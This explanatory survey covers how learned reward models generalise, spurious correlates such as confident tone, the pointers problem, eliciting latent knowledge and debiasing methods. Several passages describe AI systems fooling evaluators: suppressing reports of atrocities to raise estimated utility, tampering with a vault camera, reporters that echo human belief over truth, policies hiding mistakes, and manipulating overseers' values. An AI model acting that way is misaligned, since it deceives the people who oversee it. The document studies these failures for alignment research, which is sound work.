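# How learned reward models generalise, and how shifts in concept representations change what they value

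## Reward models, latent concepts and internal representations

A reward model is trained on human comparisons to give any response a single score. Developers use one when no formula for a good answer exists. For example, nobody can write a function that measures how clear an explanation is, but most people can pick the clearer of two explanations. The reward model learns from a limited number of these choices and then scores responses that nobody has judged, and a second model trains on those scores. The reward model's usefulness therefore depends on how well it generalises to responses unlike the ones people compared.

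Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out reward modelling as a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They separated learning what to achieve, which is the reward model's job, from learning how to achieve it. The programme rests on their explicit assumption that, with enough data, machine learning can pick up the fuzzy concepts behind a user's intentions, much as it had already picked up the visual difference between cats and dogs. They add the condition that the reward model "generalizes correctly", and list poor performance outside the training data among the known weaknesses of existing methods. Researchers working on reward models study how far that condition holds. A partly separate line of work, much of it philosophical, concerns what happens to a learned value when the concepts it refers to change.

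### From comparisons to a score

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a language model already trained on web text and then on examples of following instructions. The model writes two responses to one prompt, and a person marks the better one. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's RLHF course shows collection forms ranging from an eight-point scale to a thumbs-up, though in practice almost everyone reduces the result to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. The datasets can be modest in size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the figures for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose three-step recipe became the template, as roughly 10,000 instruction examples, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

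To build the reward model, developers typically take a copy of the instruction-tuned model, remove the part that predicts the next word and put a scalar head in its place: a small linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into one number. They then fit the whole thing to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It ties the probability of a choice to the gap between two scores:

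P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two options have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option people chose. If the scores differ by 2, this loss is 0.13 when people chose the higher-scored option and 2.13 when they chose the other. Training therefore adjusts the model mostly in response to pairs it gets wrong.

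The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 3 and 1 predict the same choice as scores of 103 and 101. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to every score for that prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. A medical answer that scores 5 is not necessarily better than a poem that scores 3, because nobody compared the two.

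The formula also rests on assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only score differences matter, and each comparison is independent of who made it. Real preferences often violate these assumptions. Lambert adds that preferences drift during labelling and depend on framing, and that a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length. This last point matters most for generalisation, because a comparison records which response won but not why.

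### From a score to a policy

The policy is the model that acts or writes, and developers train it to score well with the reward model. Left unchecked, this training could drag the policy far from ordinary text, so the standard objective includes a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ base).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and the base is the model the policy started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and it is zero when they match. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the base model to increase reward.

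This objective has an exact solution:

policy(y | x) = base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) merely rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In other words, the ideal policy is the base model with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as an update in which the base model supplies the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels in Z(x), so the freedom that the comparisons leave open does no harm here.

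β controls how strongly a reward gap changes the policy. Take two responses that the base model finds equally likely, with a reward gap of 1. At β = 1, the ideal policy produces the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1. Now suppose the base model produces the higher-scoring response only once in 10,000 tries and the other response the rest of the time. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy produces the higher-scoring one 69% of the time, even though it is so rare under the base model that human judges may never have seen it or checked its score. Actual training only approximates the ideal policy, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

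Some recipes have no separate reward model. The method of Rafailov and colleagues rearranges the solution above so that the policy trains directly on the comparisons and its own probabilities imply a reward. Recipes have also grown longer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes pipelines from 2025 and 2026 that have many rounds and get much of their reward from programs that check mathematics or code. Developers still use learned preference scores for what such programs cannot check, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) still calls the two-step procedure the standard approach.

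### Representation and read-out

Inside the reward model, the text of a prompt and response becomes a long list of numbers, the activations at the last word-piece. Call this list h, the representation. The scalar head holds a list of weights of the same length, w, the read-out. The score is their inner product (up to a constant):

r = w · h.

The model scores a response using only the information in h, and w sets how much each part of h counts. Separating the two is convenient for analysis, but training normally adjusts w together with the network that produces h. Applying any invertible linear transformation to h and the matching inverse to w leaves every score unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar freedom in ordinary language models. A change in h therefore changes the scores only if h moves relative to w.

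**Linear directions.** According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes a high-level concept as a direction in activation space, so moving h along that direction makes the concept more present. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites evidence for directions that track place, time and the truth of statements, and *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of text, that next-word training produces linear representations. But networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, which causes interference, and *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) points to features that do not lie along any single direction. A scalar head also needs concepts to be recoverable by a linear read-out. *How Many Features Can a Language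 Model Store* (2026) separates this from the claim that a network stores concepts linearly, though people often merge the two.

A **probe** is a simple classifier fitted to activations to test whether a concept can be read from them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a plain one on five open reward models. They fed in the same answers with and without an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", averaged the activation vector h over each group, and took the direction of the difference between the averages as the hedging direction, a unit vector p. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, so to test whether the score uses it, they replaced h with h − (p · h)p, which removes the hedging direction, and scored everything again. This changes the score by −(p · h)(w · p), where w is the read-out's weights, so the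 score changes only if the read-out puts some weight on p. In all five models the penalty on hedged answers shrank, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The same operation failed for agreement with the user. It could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other harm, apparently because the unwanted signal and the useful one share a direction.

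**Sparse autoencoders.** Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. It is a small network trained to reconstruct h from a few features in a very large dictionary, and those features are candidate concepts. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) placed one halfway up each of two Llama-3 models, with a dictionary 16 times the length of h, and computed the reward directly as a weighted sum of feature strengths. One feature responds to calculation and programming and has a small positive weight; another responds to ethical considerations. *SAFER* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to look for safety-related features in an existing reward model. Feature names may be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write theirs after reading passages that activate each feature. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and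 the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) reports a feature for "procedural and evaluative language" that also responds to common function words, and does not claim that its named features cause anything.

### Accuracy and confident tone

Suppose people compare answers to factual questions and want the accurate one. Accuracy is a latent variable, a quantity that is inferred and never directly observed. Annotators read the answers and judge whether they are right, within the limits of their knowledge and patience. Accuracy is also a concept, meaning a latent variable that people have a word for and may value. A confident tone, by contrast, is directly observable in the text. If accurate answers in the training data also tend to sound confident, tone is a correlate, a feature that accompanied the concept in training but can occur without it.

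A toy version shows why this is a problem for w. Let h contain just two numbers, one for accuracy (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and one for tone (1 if confident, 0 if hedged). In every training pair the chosen answer is right and confident, and the rejected one is wrong and hedged. Three different read-outs then fit the data equally well:

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on tone | Probability given to the chosen answer in training | Probability that a right, hedged answer beats a wrong, confident one |
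|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

These rows can be told apart only under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on. More data of the same kind will not separate them. The bottom row is an example of misgeneralisation, in which a model fits the training data but follows the wrong concept on new inputs.

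Real reward models fall somewhere between the rows. Fein and colleagues found that accuracy at picking the right answer over a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average when the right answer expressed uncertainty. All five models also scored blunt wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, when the hedged ones should score higher. "Confident tone" is slightly too loose a name for the correlate, however. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average reward scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with added markers of certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones. Hedging lowered the score, but added certainty did not raise it, and the human choices in the preference datasets showed the same pattern.

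That last finding complicates the toy example, in which tone and accuracy were correlated by coincidence. A reward model can also learn to reward tone because the human judges are swayed by it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared ordinary annotators with experts and found the annotators less likely to notice factual errors in assertive responses. When annotators miss such errors, they sometimes prefer the confident wrong answer, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still reward tone. More varied pairs can break a coincidental correlation, but they don't correct the judges' mistakes.

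### Three failures that look alike from outside

A high score on a bad answer can arise in three quite different ways, and discussions of reward models often run them together.

The reward model may have learned the wrong concept. In the example, h represents accuracy well, but w puts its weight on tone. This fault has been present since training, but it shows only when an answer's tone doesn't match its accuracy. New comparison pairs can expose it in a frozen model, as the tests with hedged answers do, and better comparisons are the natural remedy.

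Alternatively, the representation that the read-out uses may have shifted. In this case, w put its weight on a direction that marked accurate answers at the time, but further training or an unusual context then changed which answers the direction marks. It might now respond, for example, to whatever the current conversation treats as true. In a frozen reward model, only the input can cause this shift, whereas in a model that is still training, changes to the model's weights can also cause it. Detecting the shift requires comparing activations across time or context, for instance by fitting a probe in one setting and testing it in another. Most evidence of such shifts comes from chat models, so it applies to reward models only by analogy.

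The world-model in which the concept was defined may also have been replaced. A world-model is the set of things and relations an agent uses to predict the world. In Newton's physics, for example, the question of which of two distant events happened first always has an accurate answer. In Einstein's, the order of some pairs of events depends on the observer's motion, so "the accurate answer" is undefined until the question is made more specific. This concern rests more on argument than on experiment. Even if a reward model had learned exactly the intended concept and its activations had not shifted, someone would still have to decide what the old concept should count as in the new world-model. Probing the network cannot settle this, because the people who supplied the comparisons never faced the question.

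## Human values as functions of things nobody observes

An annotator cannot directly observe whether an answer is accurate, and the same is true of most things people care about. Nobody observes another person's happiness. They see a face, hear a tone of voice and infer the rest. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argued that this makes it hard even to state what an AI should learn when it learns human values. His argument comes down to four premises:

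1. People value the state of the world, and not their own estimate of it. Someone who wants her brother to be happy wants more than to believe that he is.
2. The inputs to people's values are latent variables in their own world-model, such as trees, other people and happiness. They are neither raw sense data nor complete physical descriptions.
3. These variables need not match anything in another world-model, or in the world.
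4. Feedback reveals only people's estimates of these variables.

If the premises hold, fitting human feedback is not enough to learn human values. Someone would first have to specify which things in the AI's world-model, or in the environment, correspond to the inputs of people's values, and what makes such a correspondence correct. The AI would then have to aim at the true values of those inputs, which the feedback never contains. Without the correspondence, Wentworth argues, the task is like imitating a text-search program without access to any text. The problem gets its name from people's sense that their latent variables point to real things, and the problem is to say which things.

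Wentworth derives all this for an idealised person, modelled as an agent with a causal world-model over variables X and a utility function u(X). The agent picks the actions with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)]. It reasons perfectly, so the difficulty does not come from human irrationality. Even so, it may never learn its actual utility. For example, it may want someone who went missing ten years ago to have had a good life, and never find out whether they did.

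### Actual and estimated utility

In Wentworth's opening example, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide in a country that gets little news coverage. The AI has no reason to single out pictures of it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a peaceful one. The pictures from a few other worlds include news photographs of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. An AI that fits these rankings may conclude that people object to mass graves in the news.

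Suppose a genocide is worth −100 and peace is worth 0, and the person gives a 1% chance to a hidden genocide behind any set of ordinary pictures. The person's estimate is then −1 for both the peaceful world and the world with the hidden genocide, and −100 for the world where the genocide makes the news. An AI that maximises this estimate gains 99 points by either preventing a reported genocide or suppressing the reports, so it will do whichever is easier. More rankings from the same person would not fix this, just as they would not fix the bias of annotators swayed by a confident tone.

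Wentworth objects to the obvious fix, which is to have people rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. He argues that people would need a world-model accurate enough to predict everything each action leads to, and that the action would have to make sense in that model. A premodern thinker, for example, could not have ranked proposals for genetic engineering, even with unlimited time to answer.

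### Concepts with no counterpart

Wentworth uses ghosts as an example of a latent variable that matches nothing in the world. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, an AI with an accurate world-model cannot act on that wish, because its model contains no ghosts. It could use the person's world-model instead, but it would then make the same bad predictions. Wentworth thinks some other concepts do match real patterns. An alien could recognise the repeating pattern that people call trees, because examining one tree gives information about others.

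In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) accepts that if there are no ghosts, none of them are unhappy, and that this resolves the ghost example for people whose beliefs already determine how they would live without ghosts. It fails in a variation where people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the happiness of their ancestors' ghosts. On learning that there are no ghosts, these people might keep the values and drop the explanation, drop both, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. They would not trust their own first reaction, so an AI that predicted it perfectly would still not know what they value. A reader replied under the post that few of a person's values depend on ghosts, and that the rest, such as protecting one's family, would still guide action. That is probably right about ghosts, but it is less reassuring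 about a variable like happiness, on which a great many values depend.

Demski's other example is depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition, though many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI that modelled only the separate phenomena might be better at treating depressed people than anyone else, yet it would have no variable for depression. It should not respond by persuading people that depression has gone away or by falling back on the cruder human model.

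Demski also doubts that translating between the two models is the right goal, since a good translation may not exist. He would rather people judge the AI's model by their own standards. They can have good reason to believe its estimates track the true level of depression better than theirs do, just as they might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's diagnosis over their own. The target has to be a correlation with the truth as people conceive of it, because the AI could achieve a correlation with people's own estimates by fooling them.

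Another objection to the third premise is that it misses the practical task. Suppose a human and an alien talk until they fully agree on what happiness refers to, and the alien still doesn't care about human happiness. The task is then to get the alien to value a concept it already has. Depending on the alien, a plain request, some labelled examples or edits to the right neurons might be enough. This is a fair point about systems known to have the relevant concept, but having the concept only makes a pointer to it possible. Labelled examples still have to distinguish happiness from everything that merely looks like it to the labeller. A capable AI will probably also have a concept of what the labeller would call happy, and the examples fit that concept at least as well.

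### People one will never meet

People value the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices affect. Wentworth's ideal agent can also value that happiness without ever thinking about it. If its utility is a sum of separate terms and its decisions change only one of them, it only needs to compare that term across its options. An observer could then record any number of its choices and learn nothing about the other terms.

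Even the choices people do make can be explained in several ways. Someone who lights incense for ghosts may also be doing it to fit in, or because they like incense. Demski cites a result by the value-learning researcher Stuart Armstrong that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because a learner restricted to them can still fit the behaviour with the opposite of the person's values.

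*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes the value generalization problem, which is how to infer the rest of a person's values from a limited sample. Even if an AI agrees with a person about every outcome the person has shown an attitude to, that alone doesn't imply that it agrees about any others. Statistics help where there are precedents, as when Spotify predicts what someone will enjoy from what other people listen to, but not with a new technology or an unprecedented catastrophe.

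But de Font-Reaulx thinks the problem is soluble, because people solve it all the time. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that the cousin would rather not find a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. A scorpion threatens health, and he has good reason to think the cousin values health. In general, he argues, people value most outcomes for what they lead to:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

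Here r(o) is how much the person values outcome o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the expected value of a further outcome x, calculated with the person's own probabilities. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and its absence 0, and she believes the vaccination cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. The vaccination then raises her expected value from −30 to −10, so it is worth 20 to her even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she thought she was immune, it would be worth nothing. A method that records only her preferences would list vaccination as something she likes and never infer that she wants to avoid flu.

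This allows inference well beyond the sample, so the fourth premise is less damaging than it appears. The method still needs Miriam's basic values and her probabilities, and a mistake in either spreads to everything the AI infers from them. Because the probabilities are hers, the method recovers what she wants given what she believes. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for a smoker who wrongly thinks smoking is harmless. The inference also uses only the person's world-model, so it does not determine what "flu" or "health" corresponds to in the AI's world-model.

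### Several problems under one name

Wentworth treats his cases as symptoms of one root problem, that utility is a function of latent variables. Demski separates five problems, because readers of the original post had taken different ones to be the main point:

- Amplified values: people can't evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to define what it would mean for them to evaluate better.
- Compressed pointers: nobody can write human values out in full, so a small amount of information has to direct the AI to them.
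- Identifiability: many different values fit the same behaviour, even with unlimited data.
- Ontology mismatch: even a perfect statement of human values would use terms that the AI's world-model may lack.
- Wireheading and manipulation: an AI that is still uncertain about people's values may gain by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

Demski reads the original post as mostly about ontology mismatch, with some of the amplification problem mixed in. These problems need different remedies. The hidden genocide is largely a failure of amplification, and a debate between AI systems that brought out every objection to a plan might expose it. The same debate would do little to help someone whose values depend on ghosts. The example of the strangers is a case of non-identifiability, which calls for better assumptions about how values relate to one another, such as de Font-Reaulx's.

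### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the gap between truth and human belief as a concrete training problem. Its example is a SmartVault, a building whose AI operates locks and other machinery to protect a diamond. One network, the predictor, predicts what a camera in the room will show next, given its current view and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge the predicted video, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements, much as a reward model does. The system then searches for actions that lead to good-looking video. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera.

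The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal variables to predict the video correctly in such cases. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People supply the training answers, but only for situations simple enough that they are sure what happened. Training on these answers can produce either of two very different reporters.

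The direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human ones. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the room. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

When people judge every situation in the training data correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have exactly the same loss. Their answers then differ only when tampering is too subtle for people to detect. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator has a lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes while the direct translator contradicts them. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its original report, describes two worlds that look identical on camera. The diamond is safe in one and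 stolen in the other, and the human simulator has to give the same answers in both.

Harder training questions can catch some bad reporters, but not all. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then supply the true answer. This catches a reporter that imitates the watcher, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. If AI assistants improve people's understanding, a bad reporter can use it too and give wrong answers only about tampering that people still can't understand.

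Christiano and colleagues also try to make the human simulator harder to learn. The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity ought to favour the translator. It does when the predictor is small, but a translator for a huge predictor could be more complex than a simulation of a person. They consider a penalty on computation time more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, but they leave this approach for further research.

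All of this is argument rather than experiment. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, and they don't claim to know which reporter would result from training. They show that good answers to checkable questions don't guarantee truthful answers to questions that can't be checked, but how often training would go wrong is an empirical question.

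### Human belief models

If feedback reveals only estimates, it might help to know how people arrive at them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea mathematically. One of its motivating examples is an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it had grasped it. A learner that accounted for this belief could credit their approval to grasping.

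Lang and Forré assume that people judge an AI's behaviour by a set of features, such as whether a proof is correct. Their framework uses three lists of numbers, each with one entry per feature:

- λ(x) is how strongly each feature is really present in x, a complete record of what happened;
- ε(o) is how strongly the person believes each feature is present after seeing o;
- R is how much the person likes each feature.

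The return function, G(x) = λ(x) · R, gives the true worth of what happened. The person's feedback is ε(o) · R. These correspond to Wentworth's actual and estimated utility. A reward model that scored by λ would resemble the direct translator, and one that scored by ε would resemble the human simulator.

Suppose the learner knows the human belief model, made up of the features, λ and ε, but doesn't know R. There might be a list R′ for which ε(o) · R′ = 0 for every o the person saw. Adding R′ to R would then leave all the feedback unchanged, but could change the return of x by λ(x) · R′. Lang and Forré call the set of all such possible changes in return the ambiguity. It disappears if the λ(x) of every possible record x is a weighted sum of the belief lists ε(o), which means the person's beliefs about what they saw vary enough to cover everything that can happen.

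Their simplest example is a child, Alice, who rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If n is how much she likes non-linear storytelling and m is how much she likes moral lessons, story 2 gives n + m = 1 and story 4 gives 3n + 2m = 4, so n = 2 and m = −1. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict her opinion of any story whose features are known. Without story 3, the learner couldn't work out how much she likes scariness unless it already knew, for example, that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

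In the next example, the evaluator judges code, and there are four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One of the four code samples contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator misses it and so never believes that a vulnerability is present. The feedback is therefore equally consistent with a return function that rewards vulnerabilities and one that punishes them. Lang and Forré then add a fifth sample with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. This removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misjudges the first vulnerable sample.

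Suppose validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability −5. The evaluator rates one valid sample at −3 because they notice its vulnerability, and rates another at 2 because they miss it. If a learner detects both vulnerabilities and assumes the evaluator did too, a least-squares fit sets the penalty at 2.5. A learner with an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs recovers the correct penalty of 5. Such a learner can therefore recover the right values even if evaluators are wrong quite often, provided that they sometimes recognise each feature that matters and the learner knows when they did.

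Modelling the evaluator's beliefs correctly does not always remove the ambiguity. In one example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), the forerunner of this framework, the learner can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another so that the changes cancel out in the evaluator's expectations. The evaluator's predicted choices stay the same, but a policy trained on the altered reward can hide its mistakes.

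Lang and Forré's result answers the premise that feedback reveals only estimates, since under the right conditions estimates are enough to recover actual values. But it assumes a function λ that connects the person's own features to what actually happened, and Wentworth's third premise is that this correspondence is missing. The main analysis also assumes that worth is linear in the features and that people can give their feedback as a number, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons.

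Nobody can write down a person's full list of features. Lang and Forré show that a substitute belief model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building one from the activations of a large pretrained model. A capable model given the full record would supply λ. For ε, they suggest the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable checkpoint. Developers would fit a linear reward read-out to the activations that stand in for the evaluator's beliefs, then apply it to the capable model's activations. Lang and Forré call imitating the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. A model prompted this way may reproduce human errors in its output while its activations still encode the truth, and the read-out would then attribute the feedback to the wrong features.

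## Telling a concept from its correlates in comparison data

A reward model could learn to prefer a confident tone even if annotators never missed an error, as long as accurate answers usually sounded confident.

A reward model generalises over a concept if its score follows the concept even when the correlates vary independently of it. In the example of accuracy and tone, rewriting a correct answer in a hesitant tone should leave its score unchanged, and replacing a true claim with a false one in the same tone should lower it. A model has to pass both tests, because one that gave every answer the same score would pass the first without tracking accuracy.

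Suppose each pair contains one accurate and one inaccurate answer, and one of the two sounds more confident. In 95% of the training pairs, the confident answer is the accurate one. A reward model that judges only by tone then picks the accurate answer in 95% of these pairs. It does equally well on test pairs from the same source, so an ordinary held-out test doesn't show that the model ignores accuracy. It scores 50% if tone and accuracy are unrelated in the test pairs, and 10% if the confident answer is accurate in only 10% of them.

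The remaining 5% of training pairs ought to correct the mistake, and in a dataset of 33,000 comparisons there would be 1,650 of them. But they help only as far as the model can recognise accuracy, which is much harder than recognising tone. Suppose the network has an internal signal for accuracy that points to the right answer in 80% of pairs, and that its errors have nothing to do with tone. With enough data, Bradley-Terry training gives each signal a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right:

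- tone: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9
- accuracy signal: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.4

When the tone and accuracy signals disagree, the best-fitting model follows tone. It therefore makes the same choices as a model that uses only tone, even though every label is correct and the data contain counterexamples. If developers rebalanced the training pairs so that tone and accuracy agreed in exactly half of them, the weight on tone would fall to ln 1 = 0, and the model would rely only on the accuracy signal for every pair.

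| Test pairs in which the accurate answer is more confident | Accuracy after training on the original pairs | Accuracy after training on balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% |

The balanced model scores lower on any test that resembles the original data, so developers who compared the two models by held-out accuracy would choose the one that ranks responses by tone.

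### Causal and spurious factors

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe the problem with a causal graph. The prompt and response determine two groups of factors, and both groups can affect the predicted score:

(prompt, response) → z_c → score

(prompt, response) → z_nc → score

The causal factors, z_c, are those that human judgement depends on, such as accuracy. The spurious factors, z_nc, such as length or a stock opening phrase, accompany good answers without making them good. In a sound reward model, z_nc does not causally affect the score. Yang and colleagues express this as an invariance condition, which requires the score to be independent of the spurious factors.

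That condition needs a careful reading. If most accurate answers are confident, even a perfect measure of accuracy will give confident answers higher scores on average, so it will not be statistically independent of tone. The condition makes sense as a claim about what happens when someone changes the spurious factors and leaves the causal ones alone:

score(z_c, z_nc) = score(z_c, z_nc′) for all values z_nc and z_nc′.

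Of the three read-outs in the earlier toy example, only the one with no weight on tone meets this condition.

Whether a factor is spurious depends on what people want from the score, not on the text alone, and it can change with the task. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in creative writing, though either can be too short or too long. A developer who removed every effect of length would therefore remove a real preference.

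### What comparisons can determine

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would leave only one possible value for it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar work out when this holds for reward differences by treating comparisons like a medical trial. The prompt and its two responses are the treatment, and the annotator's choice is the outcome. Every annotator would make some choice for every possible pair of texts, but the data contain only the choices for the pairs they saw. Four conditions are enough to infer the rest:

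- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that pair.
- Unconfoundedness: nothing influences both which pairs a person judges and what that person prefers.
- Latent sufficiency: a limited set of factors captures everything in the text that affects its reward.
- Latent positivity: every combination of those factors has some chance of appearing in the data.

Under these conditions, developers can predict the probability that one new response will be chosen over another by averaging earlier choices between responses with the same factors. The inverse sigmoid converts that probability into a difference in reward.

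Unconfoundedness fails easily when people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. For example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them. We can't tell from their choices whether the jargon suits the topic or the expert, so a reward model trained on those choices may also favour jargon when a patient asks about the same topic.

Latent positivity makes it possible to separate accuracy from tone in the data. It fails in the earlier toy example, where every accurate answer is confident. If 95% of accurate answers are confident, the condition technically holds, but few pairs help separate the two. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much such correlations harm reward models using UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness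 and three quarters instruction-following, and built training sets in which the two factors were correlated to different degrees. They tested each reward model on new pairs, some with the same correlation as its training set and some with a negative one.

| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation in the test | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
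| Accuracy, negative correlation in the test | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation rises, accuracy on familiar pairs falls by less than two points, while accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation falls by almost seven. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the column for 0.6 is close to ordinary practice. Accuracy on the two kinds of pairs differs by about five points even with no correlation in training, so correlation doesn't explain the whole loss. Both factors count towards the true reward here, so the models erred by weighing them wrongly rather than by relying on something irrelevant.

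Another experiment simulated annotators who judged either helpfulness or harmlessness and mostly wrote prompts that suited their own objective. When each objective appeared only with its own type of prompt in training, all three architectures tested scored just under 55% on the mismatched combinations. Adding mismatched examples to the training data helped all three. When such examples were scarce but present, a design with a separate output for each objective beat the plain one, and a penalty that discouraged the shared representation from encoding the objective helped further.

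Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore want developers to control which factors vary when they collect preferences, instead of accepting whatever pairs users produce. To separate the effects of accuracy and tone, a developer could write a confident and a hedged version of both a right answer and a wrong one, and have people compare the four. This would show how much each factor affects people's choices. If tone does sway the annotators, the experiment will correctly show that it does, and someone will still have to decide that the reward model should ignore it.

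### Removing a correlate that developers can name

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents CARD, a method for cases where developers already know which correlate worries them. Developers must supply a surrogate, which is an observed label for the unwanted attribute, such as a response's length or whether it contains a certain phrase. CARD defines the bias-free variables as the largest set of latent variables that are statistically independent of the surrogate.

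Ng and colleagues prove that these variables are identifiable up to an invertible transformation, which preserves all the information in them. The proof requires at least two values of the surrogate. It also requires that changing the surrogate alters the probability of any event that depends on the spurious variables. In practice, the method has three steps:

1. An encoder built on BERT, a small pretrained language model, compresses the prompt and response into two lists of numbers, one for bias-free variables and one for spurious variables.
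2. A decoder built on GPT-2 learns to reconstruct the text from both lists, while a penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the bias-free list and the surrogate.
3. A small reward network learns from the comparisons, using only the bias-free list.

On synthetic data, where the true variables are known, the recovered variables matched them with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Ng and colleagues then planted correlations in two text datasets. The sycophancy dataset used questions in which the user suggests an answer. They put "Yes, you are right." before the correct response in 80% of cases where the user was right, and before the wrong response in 20% of cases where the user was wrong. In the concept bias dataset, the model had to prefer the correct sentiment label for a shoe review. All the positive reviews in training were about colour and all the negative ones were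 about size. The test sets weakened or reversed these patterns, and the table gives each method's accuracy on its worst test set.

| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concept bias |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| CRM, an earlier method with an invariance penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Plain model on BERT representations | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

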